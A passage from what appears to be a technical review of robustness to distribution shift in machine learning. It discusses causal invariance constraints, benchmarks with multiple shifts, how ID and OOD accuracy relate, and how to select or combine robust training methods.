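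The predictor based on writing quality violates the second rule. Among the helpful reviews, 86% of the negative ones are well written (60 out of 70), compared with 69% of the positive ones (90 out of 130). To equalize the predictions within each label, a model has to reject about 14% of the well-written negative reviews and accept about 14% of the badly written positive ones. Its training accuracy falls only slightly, to 73.6%, but its predictions now depend on tone, which the rule was supposed to prevent. If book reviews later became negative and clothing reviews positive, with everything else unchanged, its accuracy would fall to 69.3%, while the predictor based on writing quality would stay at 75%.

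### The theorem and its assumptions

Kaur and colleagues prove their claim in two steps. The first shows that the independences satisfied by c are necessary for a risk-invariant predictor, one whose expected loss stays the same across a family of distributions. The proof assumes that:

- c contains every direct cause of the label among the features;
- c and the attributes together cause the input;
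- the distributions in the family differ in p(a | y), the link between attribute and label, while p(y | c) stays the same.

If a predictor violates one of these independences, some distribution in the family will give it a higher loss than the others.

The second step is to show that no independence condition holds in all the cases. For a single attribute, the table nearly proves this. Independence from the attribute fails in the causal and selected cases, and independence given the label fails in the confounded case. One other candidate, independence of the label and attribute given c, holds only in the independent case, because in the other three the label and attribute are linked by a route that does not pass through c. An algorithm that always enforces the same independence condition therefore cannot be risk-invariant for every relation between attribute and label.

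The problem is harder with more than one attribute. Suppose the label determines an object's colour, while a hidden common cause links the label to the background. The constraint for colour must then be conditioned on the label and the constraint for background must be unconditional, so no single constraint would be right for both.

The right constraint also depends on whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features. Kaur and colleagues assume in their main graph that the features cause the label, as when an annotator looks at an image and names what it shows. If the label causes the features, as when a disease changes how tissue looks, the correct constraint for the confounded case becomes the one conditioned on the label. Veitch and colleagues had already found the same dependence on causal direction for a single attribute. For medical images, the choice could depend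 on whether the label records the disease itself or a doctor's reading of the same image.

### Tests of the argument

Kaur and colleagues built datasets in which two attributes shift at once. In one, digits vary in colour, which is tied to the label, and in rotation, which is independent of it. Another varies the lighting and viewing angle of the toys in SmallNORB. They report that existing domain-generalization algorithms, which already did poorly on some single shifts, lost further accuracy when both attributes changed.

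Their own algorithm, Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM), takes a description of how each attribute relates to the label, works out which independences should hold, and penalizes violations of them during training. CACM had the highest accuracy in unseen environments on their synthetic data, digits, SmallNORB and Waterbirds, while constraints that did not match the shift gave lower accuracy. This supports the theory, but CACM also uses attribute labels and the causal relation, which most of its competitors don't use. The comparison is therefore better evidence that this information is valuable than that CACM is the best way to use it.

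Veitch and colleagues tested the two rules more directly by training the same network with each. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on Amazon reviews and added a penalty for violating one rule or the other. In one experiment, they planted an artificial clue by altering the words "the" and "a" in some reviews. The label was the review's score, which causes the text, so in theory the rule conditioned on the label should work better. When they switched the clue in the test reviews, the prediction changed for 1.4% of reviews under that rule and for 2.8% under the best version of the unconditional rule. A strong enough unconditional penalty also made the predictions stable, but much less accurate.

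On natural reviews, models predicted either a product's category, which affects the text, or a review's helpfulness, which depends on the text. The correct rule differs between the two tasks, and on each task it gave the best accuracy when the label's correlation with sentiment changed. On the category task, penalizing violations of the wrong rule made the model more sensitive to swapped positive and negative adjectives than training with no penalty did.

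The theory is less good at predicting how existing algorithms rank. On the original Waterbirds data, DANN scored highest (78.5%) among the algorithms that Kaur and colleagues compared with CACM, even though it enforces a constraint that is wrong for that dataset according to their theory. A wrong constraint can still discourage a harmful shortcut, as in the example with 90% agreement. How much it helps or hurts may depend on the strength of the penalty and on what the network would have learned without it.

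Satisfying the right rule does not guarantee robustness either. A model that gives the same answer to every input satisfies both rules but is useless. Both rules also concern averages over groups, whereas users often want each input's prediction to stay the same when only the nuisance attribute changes. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, show that this stronger property implies a conditional independence, but that the independence cannot be used to measure how close a model comes to having the property.

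### Shifts in directions absent from training

An algorithm can also fail when its causal assumptions are right, if the training environments do not vary in the way the test environment does. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study this problem for linear models that predict a number. In environment e, the inputs X and the target Y follow

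X_e = A_e + η

Y_e = β*ᵀX_e + ξ

where A_e is the shift, β* is the true effect of the inputs, and η and ξ are noise. A hidden common cause may link the two noise terms, so ordinary regression can mistake a spurious association for part of the effect. Shifts in the training data help to separate the two, because they show what happens to Y when X changes for an unrelated reason. But they reveal β* only in the directions in which the training environments differ. If training includes an intervention on one gene and none on a second, the data do not settle how much of the second gene's association with the target would survive an intervention on it.

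Kostin and colleagues therefore consider every value of β* that fits the training data and ask how badly a model β could do. If the test shift includes new directions, the worst-case error contains the term

γ′ (C + ‖Rᵀβ‖)²

Here γ′ is the strength of the shift in the new directions, Rᵀβ measures how much the model relies on those directions, and C bounds the part of the true effect that the training data leave unknown. For large new shifts, the best model sets Rᵀβ to zero and so ignores the inputs in the new directions. Even then, its worst-case error grows in proportion to γ′. More training data from the same environments would not remove this limit.

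They tested several methods on single-cell measurements of gene activity. The methods predicted the activity of each of 28 target genes from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. The training data combined undisturbed cells with cells in which an intervention had reduced the activity of one of these three genes. The test data came from the same intervention, from interventions on the other genes, or from a mixture. In a test set with 33% unseen directions, for example, a third of the cells came from an intervention absent from training.

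Anchor regression and distributionally robust invariant gradients (DRIG) protect against stronger versions of the shifts between training environments. They had the lowest error when the test set contained only the intervention seen in training. When some test cells came from new interventions, both did worse than ordinary least-squares regression, the counterpart of ERM here. The method that Kostin and colleagues derived from their worst-case analysis did best on these mixed test sets, and its lead grew with the share of unseen directions.

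This reversal occurs with the same task, kind of data and methods, so differences between datasets cannot explain it. It also helps explain Yang and colleagues' finding that reweighting and related algorithms rarely help with attribute values absent from training. The size of the effect in image classification is unknown, since the theory covers linear models and each prediction in the experiment used only three inputs. The theory also excludes shifts that act directly on the target or on the hidden common cause.

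### What the theorem leaves possible

Kaur and colleagues' theorem shows that no fixed independence constraint is right for every relation between attribute and label. It does not cover methods that adapt their constraint to the data. CACM is one such method, but it relies on information from the user, who may not have it. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) notes that sometimes people can identify at most a few arrows of the causal graph and know only part of what has shifted.

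In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) try to infer the relation instead. Their method measures how much the learned features violate each of three candidate constraints and gradually puts more weight on the one the features can satisfy while still predicting the label. They report better accuracy than fixed constraints on Colored MNIST and the best results so far on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome.

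In the example with 90% agreement, such a method would have a clear signal, because the wrong rule lowers training accuracy by 40 points and the right one doesn't lower it. With the invented book reviews, the wrong rule lowers accuracy by only 1.4 points, which a method could easily miss in a small dataset. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) also points out that, however many training examples are pooled, the joint distribution of inputs and labels does not determine which causes which. Behnam and Wang get the missing information from differences between environments and from the assumption that one of their three causal structures is correct. Their guarantees therefore depend on training environments that differ in enough ways to tell the structures apart.

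Augmentation can sometimes remove the need to choose between the rules. Perfect recolouring makes colour independent of both shape and label, whatever linked them before, so a predictor based on shape satisfies both rules. The learned augmentation in Wiles and colleagues' study approximates this recolouring. Veitch and colleagues note a similar advantage of training on altered copies of real examples, which enforces the desired invariance directly.

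The theorem has little bearing on pretraining, which adds new data instead of imposing an independence constraint. Kaur and colleagues' family of distributions also covers only changes in the relationship between attribute and label, so it may not include a new image style or an unfamiliar kind of blur.

A fixed constraint might still work well on every shift a particular user encounters. A hospital network, for example, might face only attributes that require the same rule, or correlations so weak that the wrong rule lowers performance by only a point or two. By the theorem, every fixed constraint has a bad case, but how often such cases occur in practice is an empirical question.

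## A contrary finding: methods that help on one shift tend to help on others

In most of the comparisons so far, the best method changed with the shift or the dataset. In experiments by Jeon and colleagues (2025), however, a method that improved accuracy under one kind of shift tended to improve it under the others, even if it was designed for only one. Heuristic augmentation did best overall. Jeon and colleagues took their three basic shifts (spurious correlation, low-data drift and unseen data shift) from Wiles and colleagues, so the two studies are fairly easy to compare.

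### Several shifts at once

The study's main novelty is combining shifts. For each of five controlled datasets, Jeon and colleagues chose a label and three nuisance attributes, and applied each shift to a different attribute. In dSprites, a dataset of coloured shapes, for example, an object's colour can correlate with its shape in a training set that also lacks one of the background colours. The test distribution is uniform, as in the 19-method study.

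The five controlled datasets are dSprites, Shapes3D, SmallNORB, CelebA and DeepFashion. The last two contain photographs. In CelebA the network has to recognise a person's gender, with hair colour, hair style and smiling as nuisance attributes. In DeepFashion it has to recognise dresses, with pattern, sleeve length and fabric as nuisance attributes.

Each of the three shifts can act on any of the three attributes, which gives nine cases. Pairs of shifts add 18 more, because there are three pairs and six ways to assign each pair to attributes. Combining all three shifts adds another six, for a total of 33 cases per dataset and 165 across the five datasets. Three real-world datasets with natural shifts (iWildCam, FMoW and Camelyon17) bring the total to 168 pairs of training and test distributions.

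The 26 algorithms include five architectures, the same four heuristic augmentations as in the 19-method study, and 11 specialised algorithms such as Group DRO, IRM and SagNet. The other six are vision-language models, including CLIP and GPT-4o, which classified the images zero-shot.

On the controlled datasets, Jeon and colleagues chose settings using validation images from the training distribution, which is closer to practice than using validation images that resemble the test set. But the training sets are very small. The largest has 1,600 images, and the one for spurious correlation on Shapes3D has 65. Only 1% of the images in a spurious-correlation training set break the correlation, or about one image on Shapes3D. The DeepFashion test set has 80 images, so each image changes accuracy by 1.25 points.

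### The evidence for carry-over

Many of the specialised algorithms target one shift. De-biasing methods target spurious correlation, Group DRO targets low-data drift, and SagNet targets unseen data shift. Jeon and colleagues found that where these methods helped at all, the benefit was not confined to the intended shift. The augmentations, which target no particular shift, improved average accuracy under all the shifts, whether these occurred alone or in combination.

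Combined shifts were harder than single ones on average, but spurious correlation accounted for most of the difficulty. Spurious correlation alone was harder than low-data drift and unseen data shift combined, and adding either of these to it lowered accuracy very little. For a fair comparison, Jeon and colleagues gave all the shifts training sets of the same size. They relied mainly on dSprites and CelebA for this, because the other datasets had too few suitable images.

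Spurious correlation may dominate because it can leave little accuracy for another shift to reduce. On dSprites, a network that relies only on an object's colour performs at chance, so removing a background colour from its training data can hardly lower its accuracy. A network that performs at chance only on new backgrounds loses much less accuracy. The order of difficulty also depends on how severe each shift is, and a correlation with only 1% exceptions is severe.

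### From controlled to real-world data

The average accuracies, in per cent, include:

| Method | Controlled, from scratch | Controlled, pretrained | Real-world, from scratch | Real-world, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 62.4 | 81.5 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 60.1 | 82.6 | 52.6 | 67.8 |
| ViT | 49.6 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 70.9 |
| ImageNet augmentation | 69.3 | 80.6 | 48.8 | 66.5 |
| AugMix | 69.0 | 83.2 | 52.0 | 68.1 |
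| RandAugment | 71.5 | 85.3 | 51.9 | 68.3 |
| AutoAugment | 69.7 | 85.9 | 52.2 | 70.3 |
| Group DRO | 63.3 | 81.2 | 48.2 | 64.4 |
| CausIRL (with CORAL) | 64.2 | 82.0 | 54.4 | 68.1 |

In the first column, all four augmentations beat a plain ResNet-18 by at least 6 points, and RandAugment beats it by 9. On the real-world datasets, all four score below ResNet-18 when the networks are trained from scratch. With pretraining, they beat ResNet-18 again, but a plain ViT slightly beats the best of them.

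Even the augmentations' lead over the pretrained ResNet-18 may mostly come from a larger network. Jeon and colleagues state that every algorithm used a ResNet-18. But their table of memory use on iWildCam lists 3,274 MiB for ResNet-18 and exactly 11,640 MiB for ResNet-50 and each of the four augmentations. This suggests that the augmentations used a ResNet-50, at least on that dataset. Against the pretrained ResNet-50, RandAugment's lead shrinks from 6.7 points to 0.5 and AutoAugment's from 8.7 to 2.5, while ImageNet augmentation falls behind.

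The table also shows that pretraining raises ResNet-18's accuracy on the controlled datasets by 19.1 points, about twice as much as RandAugment does. The "best overall" ranking leaves out pretraining and treats it as a condition under which to compare methods. Wiles and colleagues counted pretraining as a method, so their finding that it was often best does not conflict with augmentation coming first here.

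The appendix breaks down the real-world results by dataset. From scratch, the accuracies include:

| Method | iWildCam | FMoW | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 51.8 | 27.1 | 82.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 53.4 | 28.6 | 75.9 |
| AugMix | 51.9 | 29.9 | 74.1 |
| RandAugment | 47.5 | 31.1 | 77.2 |
| AutoAugment | 51.6 | 31.6 | 73.2 |
| SagNet | 54.7 | 29.5 | 78.6 |
| L2D | 47.8 | 23.9 | 86.3 |
| CausIRL (with CORAL) | 53.4 | 28.6 | 81.2 |

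AugMix, RandAugment and AutoAugment beat both ResNets on FMoW, but all four augmentation methods score 6 to 11 points below ResNet-18 on Camelyon17. L2D, which learns how to vary the style of training images, does best on Camelyon17 but scores below ResNet-18 on the other two datasets.

The same augmentation can also appear to help or harm on the same shift, depending on the network's initial weights. On Camelyon17, all four augmentations beat both ResNets once the networks are pretrained. Some of this could be chance. Jeon and colleagues report error margins of about half a point or less for each figure, but Koh and colleagues saw much larger differences between training runs on this dataset.

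### Zero-shot models

The contrast between controlled and real-world data is largest for the zero-shot models, which average 82.3% on the controlled datasets and 32.2% on the real-world ones. On Camelyon17 they average 58.4%, not far above guessing.

The first figure is also somewhat inflated, because the study reports results with the best prompt wording for each dataset. On dSprites, changing the wording raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers questions about images, from 49.0% to 86.4%.

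Zero-shot models are another exception to the tendency for gains on one shift to carry over to others. Most of the pretrained networks beat them under low-data drift and unseen data shift, but did worse than them whenever the training data contained a spurious correlation. Zero-shot models are not trained on that data, so they cannot pick up the correlation or learn anything about tissue slides.

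When Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned three of the open models on the real-world datasets, LLaVA-1.5 rose from 4.6% to 91.1% on iWildCam and from 51.1% to 95.3% on Camelyon17. It beat every method in the main comparison on all three datasets. InstructBLIP, a similar model, reached 99.9% on Camelyon17 but only 12.1% on iWildCam. Success on one dataset did not guarantee success on another, even among fine-tuned vision-language models. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

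### Carry-over between shifts and between datasets

When Jeon and colleagues compare two types of shift, they average over the same five datasets for each. The tasks, images and test distribution stay the same, and only the composition of the training set changes. A method that learns more from a small training set should therefore perform better under every shift. Augmentation seems to work partly this way, since it also improved ResNet-18 when there was no shift.

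The choice of attributes probably helped too, because eight of the 15 nuisance attributes are colours, sizes or lighting, which crops and colour changes can imitate. Jeon and colleagues had a similar concern, and avoided using augmentations to create most of their shifts because the methods under test might address such shifts directly.

A change from animals to tissue alters what the network has to recognise, what the nuisance attributes look like and which transformations keep the label intact. Carry-over between datasets therefore needs a separate test. The study gives no rank correlations, and its breakdown of the controlled datasets appears only in plots. Its accuracies on the three real-world datasets are enough for a rough calculation, though. Ranking the 20 trained methods on each dataset gives these Spearman correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

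| Datasets compared | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam and FMoW | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| iWildCam and Camelyon17 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| FMoW and Camelyon17 | 0.12 | 0.40 |

Methods that did well on wildlife photographs also tended to do well on satellite images, partly because a few, such as IRM, did badly on both. Neither ranking predicted the ranking on tissue images well. With only 20 methods, a correlation below about 0.45 could easily arise by chance.

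This is close to what the 19-method study found, and the two studies differ mainly in emphasis. Wiles and colleagues stressed that the best method changes from one shift to another, while Jeon and colleagues stressed that a method that helps on one shift usually helps on others.

Wiles and colleagues found that heuristic augmentation did poorly on small training sets, but it was the best method for networks trained from scratch on the very small sets used here, and this difference remains unexplained.

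### How averages pick a winner

A method can come first on average without coming first anywhere. These invented figures show gains in OOD accuracy over ERM, in points:

| Method | Spurious correlation | Low-data drift | Unseen data shift | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1 | 2 | 5.0 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 3 | 5.0 |
| C | −4 | 5 | 11 | 4.0 |
| D | 9 | 7 | 6 | 7.3 |

Method D has the best mean gain but is not the best method on any single shift. Someone who expects a spurious correlation would gain 3 more points from A than from D. Eleven of the 12 gains are positive, so a method that helps on one shift tends to help on the others, but a different method does best on each shift. The mean for C does not show that C does harm under spurious correlation.

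In the real-world results for models trained from scratch, CausIRL with CORAL has the highest mean accuracy, 54.4%, but SagNet is the most accurate on iWildCam, AutoAugment on FMoW and L2D on Camelyon17. SagNet has the best average rank, 4.3 against 4.7 for CausIRL. Their mean accuracies differ by only 0.1 points, so there is little reason to call either one the best method. The two averages can favor different methods because mean accuracy is influenced most by datasets on which methods differ widely, while ranks ignore the size of a lead.

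### When ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy

If most gains come from better learning in general, ID accuracy should predict OOD accuracy on every dataset. Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) tested this on a much wider range of data in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks with nine pretrained architectures and evaluated them on 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets from ten tasks.

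When they plotted OOD accuracy against ID accuracy, they found four patterns, which depended mostly on the task:

- On OfficeHome and DomainNet, the two rose together.
- On SVIRO, which has simulated pictures of car interiors, and on Camelyon17, networks with nearly the same ID accuracy had quite different OOD accuracy.
- On some pairs of camera locations in Terra Incognita, no network did well on the OOD images, however good its ID accuracy.
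- On other pairs from Terra Incognita, there was no clear relation.

Wenzel and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each pair of datasets and then averaged the results, because pooling the pairs can create a trend that exists in none of them. If one pair is easy and another hard, the easy pair's points lie at the top right of the plot and the hard pair's at the bottom left. Together they look like a rising line even if ID accuracy predicts nothing within either pair.

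Using their method of calculation, the average rank correlation between ID and OOD error was 0.49. Error on artificially corrupted images correlated with OOD error almost as strongly, at 0.44, but added practically nothing once they had accounted for ID error. Accuracy on other OOD datasets was the best predictor.

Augmentation improved accuracy overall here too, particularly on OOD data. But Wenzel and colleagues concluded that no single method seemed superior in all OOD settings. DeiT, a type of vision transformer, had the lowest average OOD error of the nine architectures, at 36.4%. On Camelyon17, however, its error was 15.6%, compared with 13.7% for Swin, another transformer. The architectures had different pretraining, which may explain some of the differences in error.

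Wenzel and colleagues never saw OOD accuracy fall systematically as ID accuracy rose, and they recommended maximising ID accuracy. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) replied that the earlier study had missed such cases because of the models it compared. On Camelyon17, they retrained only the last layer of ten pretrained networks, for one to ten passes through the data. Within almost every network, more training slightly raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy. This pattern was clearer among models they had deliberately trained to rely on different features. When they kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and plotted all the networks together, OOD accuracy no longer fell as ID accuracy rose, and the results matched the earlier study's pattern.

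They found inverse relations between ID and OOD accuracy, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds. On such datasets, choosing models by ID accuracy discards those with the best OOD accuracy before methods are compared.

Accuracy on in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) data can also be positively correlated across a whole test set but negatively correlated on a large part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for groups of OOD images on which models with higher ID accuracy did worse. Across 1,800 models trained on chest X-rays, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 on all images from a new hospital system, but −0.60 on a selected group of 55,000, or 77% of them. On PACS, the largest group with a correlation of −0.3 or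 lower contained only 6% of the images.

The search looks for negative correlations, so finding them is less surprising than it may appear from the numbers. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore tested the selected images on models that were not used to select them. Random groups of images kept the strong positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified images showed only a weak one, so the result does not simply reflect difficult images or wrong labels. A method that raises average accuracy at a new hospital could still make predictions worse for an identifiable group of its patients.

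### Claims of a consistent winner in 2026

Several newer papers each report a method that performs best on all or nearly all the shifts they test. Two of them concern test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained network using the unlabelled images it receives during use. Many test-time adaptation methods make the network's predictions more confident by minimising their entropy.

*Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that its method has higher average accuracy than DeYO, the next-best method, on two datasets with spurious correlations and two with changes of style. The gains range from 1.0% on PACS to 4.5% on Colored MNIST. This is some evidence that a method that helps on one kind of shift can also help on another, but none of the four datasets involves a new hospital or image corruption.

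In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) adapt several copies of a network at once, push them towards different solutions and combine their predictions. They report consistent gains of 1 to 4% over earlier methods. Their main tests use artificial corruptions, with variations such as mixed corruptions, changing class proportions and adaptation to one image at a time. They also test spurious correlations and renditions, but not tissue slides, wildlife cameras or satellite images.

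Their own check shows how easily chance could decide which method scores best. They ran DeYO five times on images with zoom blur, changing only the random seed. The final entropy was almost the same each time, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%.

*eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) proposes a training penalty based on visual explanations of a network's predictions. It reports that versions of the method consistently beat the alternatives on subpopulation shifts, where groups such as waterbirds on land are rare in training. On Spawrious, a benchmark with misleading backgrounds, the best version beat Group DRO's average accuracy by 4.5 points in the hard setting, but Group DRO excelled in the easy setting.

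## Choosing a method when the shift is uncertain

People choosing a method seldom have a benchmark that matches their data. They can try to identify the kind of shift they face, use validation data to pick among candidate methods, or train with several methods at once. All three options require some information about the shifted data.

### Diagnosing the shift

The joint distribution of inputs x and labels y factors as

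p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x)

A shift can change p(x), meaning which inputs occur, or p(y | x), meaning how the label depends on them. These changes call for different remedies, but they can look the same in overall results. Suppose that a lender trains a model to predict defaults, and that the overall default rate then rises from 7% to 10%. Either change in these invented figures would explain the rise:

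| | Self-employed applicants (%) | Defaults among the salaried (%) | Defaults among the self-employed (%) | Overall defaults (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 20 | 5 | 15 | 7 |
| More self-employed applicants | 50 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Recession among the self-employed | 20 | 5 | 30 | 10 |

If more self-employed people apply, a model that learned the right default probability for each group still predicts correctly. If it had too few self-employed applicants to learn from, the lender can collect more data on them or give their applications more weight. In the recession, the model predicts half the true risk for the self-employed. The lender then needs recent outcomes, or an additional variable, such as the applicant's industry, that accounts for the change. Giving more weight to old applications from the self-employed does not help, because they reflect the old default rate.

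The lender can detect a change in p(x) by comparing new applications with old ones. A change in p(y | x) shows up only in labelled cases, and a borrower may take years to default. Ye and colleagues' measures of diversity and correlation shift also need labelled test data.

In a 2023 paper cited in *When Shift Happens* (2025), Jiashuo Liu, Tianyu Wang, Peng Cui and Hongseok Namkoong called for a language to describe distribution shifts and used tabular datasets to illustrate the need for one. Tabular data, such as the lender's records, are common in credit scoring and medical diagnosis. But researchers had paid little attention to shifts in them, according to *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023). Rankings of methods on images may be a poor guide for the lender, especially if p(y | x) has changed.

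Diagnosing the shift does not determine which method to use either. Wiles and colleagues concluded that nobody can pick the best method in advance from the dataset alone, and that it is unclear how to pinpoint the shift in a given application. They recommended working on cases where something is known about the shift and using algorithms that can make use of that knowledge.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, show how such information could affect the choice between two methods. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) minimizes the worst average loss over all distributions within a distance r of the training distribution. Robust satisficing sets an acceptable loss, then makes the loss grow as slowly as possible with distance from the training distribution.

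Let D be the distance between the training and test distributions. The theory gives upper limits on the extra loss after the shift, and the part of each limit that depends directly on D is:

- for ERM, L × D, where L limits how fast the loss can change with the input;
- for DRO, L × max(D − r, 0);
- for robust satisficing, k × D, where k is smaller than L.

Both robust methods also add a penalty that grows with the amount of protection. Someone who knows that D is about 5 can set r to 5 and remove the DRO term, whatever the direction of the shift. If they set r to 2 and D turns out to be 10, a term of 8L remains, and robust satisficing may do better.

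This matches the general result that DRO has the advantage when the size of the shift is known but its direction is not, while robust satisficing can perform better when the direction is known but the size is badly underestimated. The supporting simulations concern stock-ordering problems, so it is unclear how much the result would matter for a large image network.

### Selecting by validation data

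The usual way to choose a method is to train several models and keep the one that scores best on validation data. That data can come from the training distribution (in-distribution, or ID) or from a shifted one (out-of-distribution, or OOD). When Wiles and colleagues tried both under unseen data shift, OOD validation data gave slightly better final accuracy on Camelyon17, while ID validation data gave better accuracy on iWildCam.

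OOD validation data can fail because they contain a different shift from the one the model will meet. If acc_g(f) is model f's accuracy on group g, and p(g) is that group's share of the data, then

accuracy(f) = Σ_g p(g) acc_g(f)

Suppose a group makes up 30% of cases in deployment but is missing from the validation data. Two models with the same accuracy on every other group get the same validation score, yet their accuracy in deployment can differ by up to 30 points. More validation data from the same source makes the score more precise but adds no information about the missing group. Good results at one new hospital are therefore evidence about the next hospital only if the same models tend to do well at both.

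A different problem arises when the validation data contain the important groups but nobody has labelled them. Yang and colleagues tested a simple rule for this case: calculate accuracy separately for each class, and stop training when the lowest of these accuracies is at its highest. The rule needs only ordinary labels. They compared it with an ideal choice that uses the actual worst-group accuracy. This table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost:

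| Selection rule | Average of six datasets | CheXpert | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 1.8 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Highest average of the class accuracies | 2.7 | 1.3 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 15.0 | 30.9 | 18.6 | 1.9 |

Choosing by overall accuracy gave much worse results on CheXpert and CelebA, where one class is much rarer than the other and a model can score well despite doing poorly on the rare class. On MetaShift, which has a spurious correlation but no marked class imbalance, the choice of rule hardly mattered. The alternative rule seems to work largely because it avoids models that do poorly on rare classes.

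The rule can still miss a rare group within a class. Suppose 95% of the images in each class have a usual background and 5% an unusual one. Model A is 98% accurate on the usual images and 20% on the unusual ones, which gives 94.1% for the class. Model B is 93% and 85% accurate, which gives 92.6%. The rule chooses A, although B is far better on the unusual images. None of the six datasets has attributes that are missing from training, so these results also provide little evidence about new hospitals or camera locations.

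### Combining methods

Training with several methods at once might reduce the need to predict the shift. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, put five kinds of method into one training procedure and compared all 32 ways of switching them on or off, including plain ERM. Each combination got the same number of trial settings. The methods were:

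- Gaussian noise added to the inputs;
- mixup;
- Wasserstein DRO, which they approximated by adversarial training with small changes to each input;
- label smoothing, which makes the training labels slightly less certain, or a related method called label relaxation;
- a "tilt" that gives more weight to examples with either high or low loss.

For images, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on 19 corruptions from CIFAR-10-C. The other main task used HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgements about which of two AI responses is better. They trained a small network on comparisons of helpfulness and tested it on comparisons of harmlessness. The network's inputs came from a larger model that had already been trained on HH-RLHF, so the shift affected only the small network.

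They selected settings on either ID or OOD validation data. For images, the OOD validation data came from three groups of corruptions (out of noise, blur, weather and digital effects) and the test data from the fourth. For the preference data, validation and test data were two halves of the harmlessness comparisons, so the validation data already contained the test shift. The error rates, in per cent, include:

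| Method | Images, ID validation | Images, OOD validation | Preferences, ID validation | Preferences, OOD validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 25.1 | 25.1 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 25.0 | 22.4 | 38.8 | 38.6 |
| Mixup | 23.0 | 22.1 | 46.1 | 40.0 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 19.5 | 16.7 | 40.1 | 39.6 |
| Tilt | 26.0 | 25.3 | 49.2 | 49.2 |
| Label smoothing | 25.8 | 25.3 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Single method chosen by validation | 24.4 | 16.7 | 48.0 | 38.6 |
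| Combination chosen by validation | 24.0 | 14.8 | 47.4 | 32.1 |

Wasserstein DRO was the best single method on the images, and Gaussian noise was the best on the preference data. With OOD validation data, combining methods cut the error by a further 1.9 points on the images and 6.5 points on the preference data.

With in-distribution validation data, combinations barely beat the selected single method, and both did much worse than the best method in the table. Choosing Wasserstein DRO beforehand would have given 19.5% error on the images, compared with 24.0% after searching all the combinations, although nobody could have known beforehand that it was the right method. The comparison shows that a wider search helps little if the validation data don't show which candidate will do well after the shift.

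The value of OOD validation data also depended on the test shift. Averaging Hanselle and colleagues' three sets of runs gives these error rates for the combinations they selected, in per cent:

| Test corruptions | Selected on uncorrupted images | Selected on the other three groups | Selected on the test group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 44.7 | 21.5 | 14.0 |
| Blur | 23.2 | 14.1 | 13.8 |
| Weather | 14.2 | 11.9 | 10.8 |
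| Digital | 14.0 | 11.9 | 10.0 |

For blur, validation on other corruptions was almost as good as validation on blur. For noise, validation on other corruptions halved the error but left it 7.5 points higher than validation on noise did. In one of the three sets of runs, validation on uncorrupted images gave slightly lower error on the weather and digital groups than validation on other corruptions. All of these corruptions affect the same kind of small photograph, so a change of hospital or country could be a much harder test.

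### When combining adds nothing

Combining more methods did not always reduce the error. On the images, the best combination of three had an error of 15.7%, the best combination of four 15.8%, and all five together 16.3%. Adding label smoothing to mixup changed the error from 23.8% to 24.2%. These differences are small enough that the extra methods may have had no effect.

Some combinations are redundant in theory. Hanselle and colleagues prove this for linear models that minimize squared error. Mixup draws a random weight λ and blends two examples in the proportions λ and 1 − λ. If R(w) is the ordinary average loss of a model with weights w, and c is the average of λ(1 − λ), the loss under mixup is

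R_mixup(w) = (1 − 2c) R(w) + 2c (mean residual)²

A residual is the difference between the correct value and the prediction. The best ordinary model with an intercept already has a mean residual of zero, so it also minimizes the mixup loss, and using mixup alone does not change the fitted model.

Gaussian noise with variance σ² adds a penalty of σ²‖β‖², where β contains all the weights except the intercept. Adding noise after mixup gives the same model as noise alone with variance σ²/(1 − 2c). If λ is uniform between 0 and 1, c is 1/6, so the combination is equivalent to noise alone with 50% more variance.

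Combining label smoothing with noise can produce models that neither method could produce alone, whereas mixup has been proved redundant in some settings. These results depend on the model and the loss. The mixup proof does not hold for logistic models trained with the usual classification loss, so users cannot rely on it to decide which methods to leave out of a deep network.

Combining methods also did not remove their side effects. Averaged over all the combinations, adding Wasserstein DRO lowered error on 15 of the 19 corruptions but raised it by 6.2 points on low contrast and 2.6 on fog. Yin and colleagues had found that adversarial training reduced accuracy on the same two corruptions. So a user who expects fog should check accuracy on fog separately, even for the combination with the best average.

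The Waterbirds experiments tested only ways of reweighting groups, so they provide no evidence about whether combining different kinds of method helps with spurious correlations. Worst-group accuracy was 76.6% with ERM, 79.7% with Group DRO and 82.4% with an intermediate amount of reweighting. Over three runs, the difference between the last two could be due to chance.

### Rankings in trajectory prediction

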